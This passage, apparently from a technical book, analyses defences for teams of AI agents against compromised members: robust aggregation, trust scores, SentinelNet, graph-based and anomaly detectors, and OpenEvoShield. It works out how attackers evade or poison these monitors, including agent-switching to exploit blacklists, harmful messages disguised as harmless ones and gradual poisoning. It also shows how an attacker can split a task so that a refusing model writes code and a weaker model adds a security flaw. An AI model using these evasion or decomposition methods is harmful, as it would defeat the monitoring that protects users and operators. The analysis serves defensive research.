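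Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no method without memory can avoid this problem altogether. Their theorem covers every method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the workers' names in each round. A median has this property, and so does any rule that looks only at the current round. For each such method there is a training problem on which its expected error stays at or above the order of

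δσ²/μ,

where μ measures how sharply the error rises around the best solution. The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) compromised workers after t rounds. For 10,000 rounds that is about 41, so it does not strictly apply to a small team.

The remedy is to have each worker send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × new gradient.

With β = 0.99, the average covers about the last 100 rounds. Averaging 100 honest values reduces their scatter from σ to about σ/10, so a compromised worker whose average is σ too low stands out. To blend in, it has to cut its bias to about σ/10, which reduces the shift in the median from 0.3σ to 0.03σ. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training converges when momentum is combined with any aggregation rule that meets their standard of robustness.

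The proof assumes that the same workers stay compromised throughout. If the attacker can compromise a different set in each round, a worker's record carries no information, because the attacker has in effect shuffled the names itself. The lower bound then applies to every algorithm, with or without memory, and convergence is impossible in the sense that the error cannot fall below a level of order δσ²/μ. That level may be tolerable where few workers are compromised and the noise is small.

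### When memory misleads

Real attackers may fall between these extremes, changing the compromised set occasionally. Dorfman and colleagues show how such an attacker can exploit the defence's use of momentum. In their example, one of three workers is compromised at any time. Suppose momentum averages over 100 rounds and the attacker moves to the next worker about every 33 rounds. Each worker is then compromised for 33 rounds and honest for the next 67. After those 67 rounds, its average still contains 0.99⁶⁷, or 51%, of the bias the attacker planted.

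After the first full cycle, all three averages are therefore wrong in the same direction, by at least half the amount the attacker chose. No method of combining them can recover the true value, even though two of the three workers are honest at every moment. In a simulation of 3,000 rounds on a simple problem, the attacker switched workers about 90 times, and training stalled at an error that grew with the strength of the attack. The error showed no such trend when the attacker stayed with one worker.

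When a method has a longer memory, the attacker has more time to benefit from each switch. Dorfman and colleagues compare how far back four methods look when training lasts T rounds. The last column ignores constant factors.

| Method | Length of history | If T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | T | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) | 316 |
| Worker momentum | √T | 100 |
| DynaBRO | log T, on average | 13 |

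SafeguardSGD clears its records at the end of each window, so it can withstand changes made then, but an adaptive attacker has no reason to wait until a window ends.

DynaBRO, the method that Dorfman and colleagues propose, collects its history inside a single round.

1. The server flips a coin until it gets heads. J is the number of flips.
2. Each worker computes 2^J gradients for the model as it currently stands.
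3. The server makes three robust estimates. The first, g₀, uses one gradient from each worker. The second, g_(J−1), uses each worker's average over half its gradients, and the third, g_J, uses the average over all of them.
4. It adjusts the model according to g₀ + 2^J × (g_J − g_(J−1)).

The last formula looks strange, but J takes the value j with probability 1/2^j, which cancels the factor 2^j. On average, the adjustment is

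g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) + (g₂ − g₁) + …,

and everything cancels except the last and most accurate estimate. To limit the cost, the server uses g₀ alone whenever 2^J exceeds T. With 10,000 rounds, the last estimate uses 2¹³ = 8,192 gradients per worker, although a worker computes only about 13 per round on average. The hidden bias becomes very small, in return for somewhat noisier individual steps.

An attacker now gains nothing by switching workers between rounds, because no record carries over from one round to the next. This does not contradict the impossibility result, which concerns workers that compute one gradient per round. DynaBRO has each worker compute several before the attacker switches workers, so it matters whether the attacker can switch mid-round. Poisoned data could have the same effect as switching mid-round if only some of a worker's samples were poisoned.

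If a switch happens within a round, g_J and g_(J−1) may be far apart, and the formula would multiply the difference. DynaBRO therefore checks whether honest noise could explain the difference, and uses g₀ alone if not. The bound on the error (the average squared size of the true gradient) has two main parts. Apart from logarithmic factors, one is proportional to 1/√T and the other to D/T, where D is the number of rounds with a switch inside them. If D is at most of order √T, the second part shrinks at least as fast as the first.

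Ignoring constants, DynaBRO can therefore withstand about 100 such rounds in 10,000 (1%), or 1,000 in a million (0.1%), with no real loss of speed, so the tolerated share falls as training gets longer. Beyond √T such rounds, the guarantee weakens in proportion to D, though training still converges if D grows more slowly than T. If every round contains a switch, some error remains however long training runs. The proof also requires that fewer than half of the workers be compromised at any time, that the noise have a hard upper limit, and that all workers draw on the same kind of data.

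In a test on handwritten digits, the experimenters compromised 8 of 17 workers and drew a new set of eight at regular intervals. Momentum averaged over about 100 rounds failed when the set changed every 100 rounds, but momentum averaged over about ten still worked well with changes every 20. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed about the same even with changes every five rounds.

In a second test, on small colour photographs, up to 18 of 25 workers could be compromised at once, more than the theory allows. DynaBRO did much better than momentum in two of three settings, but momentum was slightly ahead in the mildest, so a short memory is not always best. Both tests used randomly chosen compromised workers and left out the check for switches within a round, so neither shows how DynaBRO would do against an attacker who timed its switches to cause the most damage.

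### Cached messages and trusted data

The later paper *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) relies even more heavily on memory. It considers a server that contacts only some of its workers in each round, as is common when the workers are people's phones. As with a random committee, most of the workers contacted may happen to be compromised. If 20 of 100 workers are compromised and the server contacts ten at random, this happens in about 0.4% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance that it happens at least once is 98%.

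The DeMoA method stores the latest message from every worker. The server combines the ten fresh messages with 90 stored ones, so compromised workers never account for more than 20% of these messages. In experiments with 20% of workers compromised and 10% contacted per round, DeMoA was the most accurate of the methods tested.

The guarantee holds for a fixed set of compromised workers, but an attacker that moves between workers would undermine it. The attacker could compromise one worker, send a bad message, and move on to another. The message would stay in the store until the server next contacted the first worker, which takes ten rounds on average with 10% participation. DeMoA gradually reduces the weight of old messages, but an attacker that kept moving could still have bad messages from far more than 20 workers in the store at once.

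Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, drop the assumption of a fixed set entirely. The honest and compromised workers may change at every step, and a single honest worker is enough. Their method, BANT, can do this because the server has a small set of data that it trusts. For each gradient g that a worker sends, the server calculates

error now − error after applying g,

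using only the trusted data. If the result is zero or negative, the server ignores the gradient. Otherwise the result raises the worker's weight, which also depends on its earlier results. A good record can therefore make a worker more influential, but it cannot get a harmful gradient past the current check.

The trusted data give the server information that the impossibility result assumes it lacks. Some error always remains. Part of it shrinks as the trusted set grows, and another part depends on how much the honest workers' data differ. Progress also slows when few workers are honest. With one honest worker in 100, one term of the bound is 100 times as large as it would be if all were honest.

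For the software team, a private set of tests could serve as the trusted data. The company would run every program against them, regardless of which agent wrote it or how good that agent's record was. The tests would catch programs that fail at their job. But a program that passes every test and also copies customer records to an outside address would get through, because the tests cover only what the company thought to check.

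Researchers do not yet routinely assume that the identities of compromised agents change, even when studying cooperating agents. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026), for example, defines its optimal strategy for a compromised agent whose identity is unknown but fixed.

### Trust scores

A trust score is a memory of the same kind. Suppose the company gives each agent a score between 0 and 1 and updates it after every job:

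new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × result,

where the result is 1 for good work and 0 for harmful work. The company stops using an agent when its score falls below 0.5. Like β in momentum, λ decides how far back the score reaches.

| λ | Harmful jobs needed to bring a perfect score below 0.5 | Good jobs needed to bring a score of 0 above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 69 |

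When the memory is long, an attacker who takes over an agent with a perfect record can do harm 68 times before the company reacts. The last column shows the effect on honest agents. If the company restores a compromised agent from a clean copy, that agent may need to do 69 good jobs to make up for what the attacker did in its name.

With a memory as short as λ = 0.7, any two failures in a row bring an agent below the threshold. An honest agent that fails on 10% of its jobs will fail twice in a row after about 110 jobs on average, so the company would keep dismissing its honest agents.

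A patient attacker can also stay above the threshold indefinitely. With λ = 0.9, an agent that repeatedly does two good jobs and then a harmful one never falls below 0.63. It can save the harm for the jobs that matter, since the formula gives a renamed variable the same weight as a change to the payment system. Weighting results by what is at stake would make good behaviour harder to fake. But no score can prevent the first harmful act by an agent with a clean record, which may be enough to leak the customer records, so the company still needs to limit what each agent may do, however much it trusts that agent.

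An agent with a bad score can leave and come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick analysed this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), using a repeated game in which players meet new partners and can change their names freely. If players trusted newcomers, cheats would keep coming back under new names. Players therefore have to treat newcomers with suspicion until they prove themselves, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick found that no other arrangement could do substantially better as long as players could change names freely.

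In the company's scheme, a newcomer's score would have to start below 0.5. If it started at 0 with λ = 0.9, the newcomer would need to do seven good jobs on probation, perhaps with another agent checking each one. That is reasonable for a reviewer that will stay for months, but the database specialist may exist for only one job, so it would never finish its probation.

Entry fees and verified identities, which make rejoining harder, would also reduce this drawback. Friedman and Resnick suggest both. Their version of a verified identity is a single identifier that a trusted authority issues and the participant cannot replace. Karimireddy and colleagues also recommend registering all workers in advance.

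Registration ties a name to an owner, but a new model, a changed memory or a poisoned page can still alter the agent behind the name. The company could reduce this problem by starting a new record whenever it replaces an agent's model or restores its memory, but it can't do this for changes it doesn't notice, such as the poisoned page.

### A permanent blacklist in SentinelNet

*SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) scores language-model agents that debate a question over several rounds and then vote on the answer. Some of the agents act as sentinels. Each sentinel uses a small model that Feng and Pan trained on more than 100,000 pairs of examples to prefer accurate, constructive messages to misleading ones. In every round, the sentinel scores each agent's message, blacklists the k agents with the lowest scores, and ignores them for the rest of the debate.

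Feng and Pan report that SentinelNet detects close to 100% of malicious agents within two rounds. But when they compared it with two other defences on six sets of questions, it missed 9% to 14% of the malicious agents. It classified 85.9% to 92.1% of all agents correctly, with a false positive rate of 8% to 13%. Feng and Pan do not explain the difference, so the detailed figures are safer to rely on. The other two defences did much worse, classifying 68% to 79% of agents correctly.

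The evaluation used debates among five honest and three malicious agents. By the third round, the group answered 90% to 94% of questions correctly under the weaker attacks and 83% to 88% under the stronger ones, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack. Three of the six attacks were of kinds absent from the scoring model's training data.

Feng and Pan describe no test in which an agent changes sides. They do discuss attackers who adapt, including some who introduce small distortions over several rounds. They argue that repeated scoring by independent sentinels would catch them, but report no experiment on this.

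SentinelNet's design handles one kind of switch well, in which an agent is honest at first and lies later. It scores each message by its content and the debate so far, so honest messages in early rounds do not raise the score of a later lie. A lie in round three gets a low score, provided the scoring model recognises it as a lie.

The sentinel's record of bad behaviour, by contrast, lasts for the whole debate. Suppose k is three, the number of malicious agents in the tests, and the scoring model never makes a mistake. Suppose also that the attacker can control three agents at a time. In round one, it compromises three of the eight agents, and the sentinel blacklists them. The attacker then releases them and compromises three others, which the sentinel blacklists in round two. The sentinel now reads messages from only two agents. In round three, the attacker compromises both, so the sentinel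 reads only the attacker's messages and ignores the six agents that are now honest.

This is a calculation from the published rule, and a real attacker might not be able to move so quickly. It also assumes that the sentinel stays honest and is not one of the eight. The rule has a related flaw even without an attacker. It always blacklists the k lowest-scoring agents, so if all eight are honest, the sentinel still excludes k of them in the first round. Setting a minimum score or letting blacklisted agents return after a time would avoid this.

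Karimireddy and colleagues describe the same choice in distributed training. They call permanently removing suspected workers a high-risk decision, and note that methods which clear the list at fixed intervals are sensitive to the length of those intervals. A company that runs its own agents can do better by restoring a suspected agent, including its memory, from a clean copy and readmitting it with a new record. SentinelNet cannot do this because Feng and Pan designed it for agents that may belong to different owners, where the defender can read the agents' messages but cannot reset the agents.

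## Detectors trained on one team's normal behaviour

SentinelNet judges agents by what they write. A graph-based detector also considers who sends messages to whom, because a compromised agent tends to influence the agents that read its messages. Both learn from recorded conversations and rely on new conversations resembling them. An attacker can exploit this by writing harmful messages that look harmless. The company can also accidentally make the detector less reliable when it adds an agent or a tool.

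### From messages to a score

*G-Safeguard* takes four steps after each round of conversation.

1. A text model turns what each agent has written so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The messages on each link get an embedding too.
2. A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers by combining them with those of the agents that send it messages. Each further update brings in information from one link further away.
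3. A classifier turns the result into a probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The system removes the outgoing links of every suspect, so that nobody receives its messages in the next round.

A simplified version of the second step uses one number per agent. Suppose the wording of their messages gives the web reader a suspicion of 0.8, the coder 0.1 and the reviewer, whose comments are often critical, 0.6. The web reader sends messages to the coder, and the coder sends messages to the reviewer. Each agent's new number is half its own plus half the average of its senders' numbers, which puts the coder at 0.45 and the reviewer at 0.35. If the planner now adds a direct link from the web reader to the reviewer, the reviewer's number becomes 0.53, even though the wording of every agent's messages is the same. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector would silence an honest reviewer because of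 the new link. A real network learns how to combine the numbers, and it might learn to allow for this if it is trained on enough topologies.

The training data came from teams of GPT-4o-mini agents in which the researchers had chosen the attackers, so they could label every agent correctly. *G-Safeguard* measures attack success as the share of agents that behave maliciously or wrongly, not the share of attempts that succeed. The table gives that share for misleading instructions on common-sense questions.

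| Topology | Before agents exchange messages | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 29.1% | 45.9% | 27.5% |
| Tree | 29.1% | 45.3% | 31.9% |
| Star | 29.1% | 48.8% | 29.1% |
| Random | 28.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |

The detector kept the share of misbehaving agents close to where it started, so it mainly stopped the attack from spreading. It did less well in some other settings. When the agents ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and the attack misused their tools, the detector raised the share in all four topologies, for example from 17% to 25% in the star topology.

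A detector trained on teams of eight agents also worked in larger teams. In a team of 65, it cut the share after three rounds from 51% to 12%. The researchers infer that it would also work when the topology constantly changes, but they did not test this.

Cutting an attacker's links does nothing about the agents it has already convinced. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls these agents infected. Dealing with only the original attackers left the attack success rate 11% higher for memory attacks, and 30% higher for tool attacks, than dealing with the infected agents as well. The detector therefore estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. The defence then replaces attackers with copies of the agent that looks least suspicious, and uses a language model to remove harmful content from infected agents' replies. On common-sense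 questions with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 59.3% without a defence, 31.7% with G-Safeguard and 23.3% with INFA-Guard.

Two parts of this design could cause trouble in a team like the software company's. The copy has the other agent's role, memory and tools, so a suspected database specialist might come back as a second reviewer, and nobody could then query the database. INFA-Guard also assumes that an infected agent is directly linked to an attacker or another infected agent. If a compromised web reader misleads the coder and the planner then cuts the link between them, the coder looks like an infected agent with no source. INFA-Guard then either labels the coder harmless or shifts suspicion to its neighbours, and both would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues do not report testing this case.

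### Learning only from harmless traffic

A detector trained on labelled attacks learns about attacks that somebody has already thought of. *SAIGuard* instead learns only from harmless runs. Before an agent receives a message, a graph neural network estimates how the message would affect the recipient and the agents further along. A second network then tries to reconstruct those estimates. Because it was trained only on harmless traffic, a large reconstruction error suggests unusual activity.

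SAIGuard calculates this error for each agent and for the whole team. In a trial with six agents, a tool attack changed no single agent's state by more than 3% but changed the combined state by 52%, which is why the team's error matters.

The alarm threshold comes from the errors on harmless runs:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where MAD is the median distance from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the errors follow a bell curve. If harmless messages have a median error of 10 and a MAD of 2, the threshold is 18.9.

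Across four types of attack, each tried on chain, tree, star and random topologies, SAIGuard cut the average attack success rate from 34.6% to 5.4%, while G-Safeguard cut it to 17.4%. With SAIGuard, the team got 89.8% of tasks right, up from 63.8%. The main reason may be when and how SAIGuard intervenes, rather than better detection. It acts before a message is delivered, and it cleans a suspicious message or asks for a new one instead of isolating the sender. Removing the simulation of a message's effects lowered a combined measure of precision and recall only from 98.7% to 96.0%.

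The multiplier of 3 is a compromise. In tests with values from 1 to 6, low values produced too many false alarms and high values missed attacks, but values from 2 to 4 worked well. The best value may depend on team size, because SAIGuard raises an alarm if any one agent's error, or the team's, exceeds the threshold. If errors were independent and normally distributed, a team of eight would set off a false alarm in about 1.2% of checks and a team of 80 in about 10%. SAIGuard still kept the attack success rate low in teams of 80, but it could have done so while raising frequent false alarms.

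### Harmful messages that resemble harmless ones

A detector can perform very well in tests because the attackers in those tests are easy to spot. In earlier studies, the attackers wrote long, insistent arguments, while the honest agents wrote short notes about the task. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) argue in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* that training on such attackers can leave a detector vulnerable to subtler ones.

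Their theorem concerns a detector that gives each embedding a score and accepts it if the score is zero or higher. It makes two assumptions. Every harmless message scores at least γ, and the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between embeddings. A harmful message at distance d from a harmless one then scores at least

γ − L × d,

which is zero or more whenever d is at most γ/L. If γ is 2 and L is 4, the detector has to accept everything within 0.5 of any harmless message. When the attackers in the training data are far away, the detector can separate the two groups perfectly without drawing a tight boundary, so this accepted zone may be wide.

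The theorem does not show that a message inside the zone can still do harm, so the researchers tested this with three attacks on teams that answer multiple-choice questions. In Slow Drift, the attacker starts with an almost normal message and moves a little closer to the wrong answer in each round. In Benign Wrapper, the attacker places a short harmful instruction inside a long harmless text. In Chaos Seeding, the attacker pushes honest agents to disagree with one another, so that harmless messages spread out and the attacker's message no longer stands out.

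The wrapped messages closely resembled harmless ones, with an average distance of 0.156 from them, compared with 0.236 for the obvious attack. Two harmless messages that supported different answers were 0.162 apart, so an honest agent with a minority opinion looked slightly more unusual than the attacker.

The table gives the share of questions that a team of small open models answered correctly. GUARDIAN is another graph-based detector, and the last column shows the defence the researchers propose.

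| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Obvious attack | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Slow Drift | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Benign Wrapper | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
| Chaos Seeding | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

Compared with no defence, G-Safeguard raised the team's accuracy by 21.0 points under the obvious attack, but by only 6.8 under Slow Drift and 4.0 under Chaos Seeding. Under Benign Wrapper, it lowered accuracy by 9.4 points. A detector that cannot tell the attacker from honest agents may remove honest agents and leave the attacker in place.

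The disguises also made the attacks weaker. Without a defence, the obvious attack did by far the most damage. Even against G-Safeguard, it left the team less accurate than Slow Drift or Chaos Seeding did. Only the third disguise, Benign Wrapper, did more damage than the obvious attack against that defence.

The failure also depends on the task and the model. Zhang, Zheng and Chen tested three models on three sets of questions. Averaged over their three attacks, G-Safeguard's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 15.0 points to a gain of 8.7, and it raised accuracy on school mathematics with every model. But these attacks follow set strategies, and an attacker who could see the detector's scores and keep revising its messages, as in *The Attacker Moves Second*, might do better.

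The proposed defence uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every word it could write next, which the text of a message does not contain. The model is uncertain when these probabilities are spread over many words. The defence averages this uncertainty over the most uncertain words in a message, then either withholds messages with low confidence or tells the recipients to give them less weight. It beat both graph-based detectors in all nine combinations of model and task.

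The confidence-based defence improved on no defence by 26.2 points under Slow Drift, but by only 9.0 under Benign Wrapper and 6.6 under Chaos Seeding. These attacks are also a weak test of it, because the researchers designed them to fool embeddings. An attacker could train a model to state wrong answers confidently. The operator also needs each agent's word probabilities, which an agent from another company might not supply or might falsify.

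Both signals weaken as the conversation goes on, because honest agents begin to repeat what the attacker has said. Zhang, Zheng and Chen measured how well each signal separated attackers from honest agents, on a scale that appears to run from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). When they removed no messages, the confidence signal's score under the disguised attacks fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third, and the embedding signal's score fell from 0.60 to 0.50.

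When agents have more connections, the attack succeeds more often and the signals fade faster. In a sparse random network, where each possible link had a 10% chance of existing, the attacker got its chosen answer 16% of the time. In a fully connected team, it did so 48% of the time, and the signals had faded below the researchers' threshold after one round. A planner that adds links during a job therefore gives the detector less time to act.

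### When honest agents start to look suspicious

Drift is a change over time in the data a detector receives, and honest agents alone can cause it. In the SAIGuard example, the threshold was 18.9. The database specialist then joins and sends queries and tables of a kind the detector was not trained on. If the specialist's harmless messages have a median error of 17 with the same spread as before, the detector will flag about 26% of them.

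The company could raise the threshold to 25.9, which suits the specialist. But SAIGuard uses one threshold for all agents, so a harmful message from the coder with an error of 22 would no longer trigger an alarm. Separate thresholds for each role would avoid this, although a new agent has no record to base one on.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built *OpenEvoShield*, a detector that keeps learning while the team works. They argue that it should learn at two speeds. The part that recognises attacks should learn fast because attackers change their methods quickly. The part that tracks honest behaviour should learn more slowly, since that behaviour changes gradually and a detector that adjusts to every change may come to treat attacks as normal.

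1. It measures two kinds of change. One signal compares the current round with recent attacks and with recent normal traffic. The other measures how far the content of messages has moved from the average of normal traffic over the last 20 rounds. The signals set two learning rates, normally 0.001 for the attack side and 0.0001 for the normal side.
2. On the normal side, it keeps a boundary around the region where 95% of past normal rounds lie, and moves the boundary's centre slightly towards the latest round. A small language model also reads each agent's last five rounds and rates how normal they look.
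3. On the attack side, three classifiers learn from the latest round. A penalty discourages changes to the parts of each classifier that were important for recognising earlier attacks, so that it does not forget them.
4. It combines evidence about single agents, small clusters and the whole team. If an attack fits no known category, it labels the attack as unknown.

The test lasted 100 rounds. During the first 30, the attacks and the honest agents' behaviour stayed stable. From round 31 to round 70, a new variant of attack arrived every five rounds while honest behaviour shifted. In the last 30 rounds, four types of attack new to the detector appeared, and honest behaviour shifted further. INFA-Guard learned only from the first 30 rounds. A version with simple updates kept learning throughout the test at a single speed.

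The table gives attack success rates for misleading instructions on common-sense questions.

| Defence | Rounds 1–30 | Rounds 31–70 | Rounds 71–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 65.3% | 73.8% |
| INFA-Guard, fixed | 23.3% | 45.8% | 62.5% |
| INFA-Guard, simply updated | 22.5% | 29.8% | 40.5% |
| OpenEvoShield | 20.1% | 24.5% | 28.5% |

### How much of the decay is real

Attacks against INFA-Guard, the fixed detector, succeed almost three times as often at the end as at the beginning. Part of this rise comes from stronger attacks, because they also succeed much more often when there is no defence. Compared with no defence, INFA-Guard lowers the success rate by 18.2 percentage points in the first phase, 19.5 in the second and 11.3 in the third, so by this measure it gets worse only in the last phase. Tool and memory attacks show the same pattern.

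INFA-Guard does less well when measured by the share of attacks it stops among those that would have succeeded without a defence. That share is 44% in the first phase, 30% in the second and 15% in the third. An operator who wants to know how many attacks a detector prevents might prefer the earlier measure, while one who wants to know whether it still recognises attacks might prefer this one. Both measures decline in the last phase.

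The starting figure of 18.2 points is itself doubtful. Zhang, Li and colleagues say they used a Gemini model, but their first-phase figures for INFA-Guard match, to the decimal, those that Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate without a defence was 59.3%, not 41.5%. Against that baseline, INFA-Guard removed 36.0 points. Its benefit could therefore have shrunk more than the drop from 18.2 to 11.3 points suggests, although the two baselines come from different models. This mixing of results also explains why AgentSafe, an older defence, seems to raise the first-phase attack success rate from 41.5% to 55.6%.

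The comparison between fixed and updated detectors in the later phases does not rely on the copied figures. In the last phase, simple updating lowers the attack success rate by 22.0 points and OpenEvoShield's more elaborate design lowers it by another 12.0, so most of the improvement comes from continuing to learn.

OpenEvoShield identified 61.8% of attacks of unseen types, compared with 19.3% for the simply updated detector and 3.1% for the fixed one. This figure seems to count only attacks that the detector labelled as unknown. Removing the part that applies the label reduced the figure to zero, but raised the attack success rate in the last phase only from 15.8% to 22.5%. The detector was evidently stopping many new attacks without labelling them as unknown.

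OpenEvoShield's false positive rate rose only from 3.5% in the first phase to 4.8% in the last. The rate for GUARDIAN, which does not adapt, rose from 6.4% to 9.2%, so the drift in this test made a fixed detector worse but not useless. Careless updating could do more harm. In one case study, honest agents received two new tools in the same round that a memory attack began. The false positive rate of the simply updated detector reached 18.3%, while OpenEvoShield's stayed at about 4%. OpenEvoShield still took time to adjust to the attack. The team withstood it 72.1% of the time at first, the same as without a defence, and took six rounds to reach 87.4%.

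It is less clear that the slow-moving boundary explains the success. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the boundary's centre covers 1% of the distance to a new normal in 100 rounds. Even at the highest rate in the case study, 0.00038, it would cover less than 4%. The boundary therefore hardly moved during the test, unless the program makes many updates in each round.

Yet removing the whole normal side raised the false positive rate in the second phase from 4.2% to 11.3%. The small language model belongs to that side and may be the main reason the rate was lower with it in place. In the case study, it gave the honest agents with new tools an average normality score of 0.87 and the attacker 0.19. If this explanation is right, honest newcomers are protected by a judge that can interpret their messages, and such judges are vulnerable to an attacker who searches for wording that fools them.

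Three features of the test make it easier than real use. New attacks came on a schedule, whereas an attacker who watched the team could change methods as soon as the detector caught up. OpenEvoShield took five to eight rounds to recover from each new variant, so a quick attacker could keep it permanently behind, although each new variant in the test lowered its performance by only 1.5 to 2.5 points. The update rule also relies on knowing after each round which agents were really compromised, which the software company would not know. Finally, the test did not include attackers who know how the detector works, which Zhang, Li and colleagues leave to future work.

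The paper's description of its experiments is also unreliable in places. The formula for the attack signal, as printed, gives the highest values to rounds that look normal, which suggests a reversed sign. A checklist at the end describes a different system, PropGuard, and reports single runs without error bars. If the OpenEvoShield results also come from single runs, the smaller differences between methods may be due to chance, though the 34-point gap between OpenEvoShield and the fixed detector in the last phase is probably too large for that.

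### Teaching the detector to accept an attack

If a detector keeps learning, an attacker can try to poison it, which means feeding it data that will make it behave as the attacker wants. For example, the attacker could send a long series of messages, each barely acceptable, until the detector classifies a harmful message as normal.

A model with one number per message shows what this would take. Honest messages average 0, and the detector accepts anything within 1 of its centre, which starts at 0. The harmful message is at 3, so the attacker has to move the centre to 2. After each message it accepts, the detector updates the centre:

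new centre = (1 − α) × old centre + α × message.

The attacker always sends a message 1 above the current centre, the most it can get away with, and so raises the centre by α. When the centre is at c, an honest message pulls it back by α × c on average. If a share q of the messages comes from the attacker, the two effects balance at

c = q / (1 − q).

An attacker who sends 20% of the messages can move the centre only to 0.25, however long it tries. To move it to 2, the attacker would have to send two thirds of the messages. A small minority therefore cannot retrain this detector, as long as honest agents keep writing as before.

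But honest agents repeat what they read, as Zhang, Zheng and Chen observed. If the average honest message moves 90% as far as the centre does, the honest agents pull it back only a tenth as hard. The balance point moves from 0.25 to 2.5, so 20% of the messages is enough. The learning rate determines how long this takes.

| Learning rate α | Messages to move halfway to a new normal | Messages the attacker needs to move the centre to 2 |
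|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6,900 | 200,000 |
| 0.001 | 690 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 2,000 |

The middle column assumes that the company has changed its team and that all new messages are harmless. A slower rate delays the attacker, but it also delays acceptance of the database specialist by the same factor. The memory of a trust score involves the same trade-off.

OpenEvoShield may be easier to poison than the one-number model. Its published procedure updates the normal boundary in every round, before deciding whether the round contained an attack, and mentions no filter to exclude attacks. A message could therefore shift the centre even if the detector then flagged it. In the one-number model without a filter, an attacker who sends 20% of the messages could move the centre to 2 by sending messages slightly beyond 10, with no help from honest agents. Extreme messages would also widen OpenEvoShield's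 boundary, because it fits the boundary's shape to the spread of the data.

In practice, the company would probably remove an agent whose messages kept triggering alarms. One agent would also have less influence than in the model, because OpenEvoShield summarises the whole team's round in one embedding.

The classifiers on the attack side are harder to mislead while they receive correct labels. If the company replaced these labels with the detector's own verdicts, each missed attack would train the classifiers to treat such messages as harmless. Each classifier also loses some of its reward when it disagrees with the majority, so if two of the three are wrong, the third is pushed towards their mistake.

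All of this follows from the update rules, but no experiment on agent teams has shown it. The closest evidence is Slow Drift, which gradually changed a conversation while the detector stayed the same. It reduced G-Safeguard's benefit in a few rounds, but an attacker would have to stay in the team much longer to poison a detector that learns slowly.

To guard against a patient attacker, the company could keep a collection of known attacks and reject any update that makes the detector miss one it used to catch. It could also keep a frozen copy of the detector and investigate when the two versions start giving different results. These checks would limit how far an attacker could move the boundary unnoticed, although an attack unlike any in the collection might still get through.

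When the company itself adds a specialist or a tool, it can set the detector's thresholds without using live traffic, by first running the new team on harmless jobs, cut off from outside material. SAIGuard's training method would suit this because it needs no examples of attacks. However, the planner may recruit a specialist halfway through a job, when there is no time for a trial. The company could set thresholds in advance for the groupings it expects, and give any other new grouping fewer permissions until it has enough harmless data. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for the specialist to join and attack before the detector can tell whether an agent is compromised or just unfamiliar.

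## Attackers who recombine their own models and agents

The detectors described so far watch the software company's own agents, but an attacker can run its own agents outside the company and send in only the result. Suppose the attacker wants the company to accept a useful program with a deliberate security flaw. A leading commercial model could write this program but refuses to. A small model that anyone can download will attempt it, but its code doesn't work. The attacker therefore has the first model write a version without the flaw and the second model add the flaw.

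The same approach suits any task that splits into a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful one. Separate safety tests would clear both models, because the commercial model refuses the whole task and the other model fails at it. Stricter refusals would not solve the problem, because the attacker only asks the commercial model for ordinary code.

### The 2024 experiment

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) measured how much such combinations add over a single model. Its 300 test cases paired each of 100 programming problems with three possible vulnerabilities. One of three Claude 3 models solved the problem from a prompt that did not mention the vulnerability, and one of five weaker open models then edited the solution to add it. GPT-4 judged whether the resulting code worked and contained the vulnerability. For comparison, each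 model also attempted the whole task alone, both in a single step and in two separate steps.

The table gives success rates, and its second column shows the better of the two solo attempts. Working alone, Haiku succeeded at most 3.0% of the time, and Sonnet and Opus never succeeded.

| Weaker model | Alone | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
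| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |

In the best-known result, Llama 2 70B and Opus together succeeded 43% of the time. Jones and colleagues report that each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. That is true of single-step attempts, but Llama reached 3.3% when it split the task by itself. Since splitting the task achieved so little without a second model, the gain came from combining different models. GPT-4 judged the code and no security expert checked it, but GPT-4's errors are unlikely to explain a jump of about 40 points.

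### Newer models, and copies of one model

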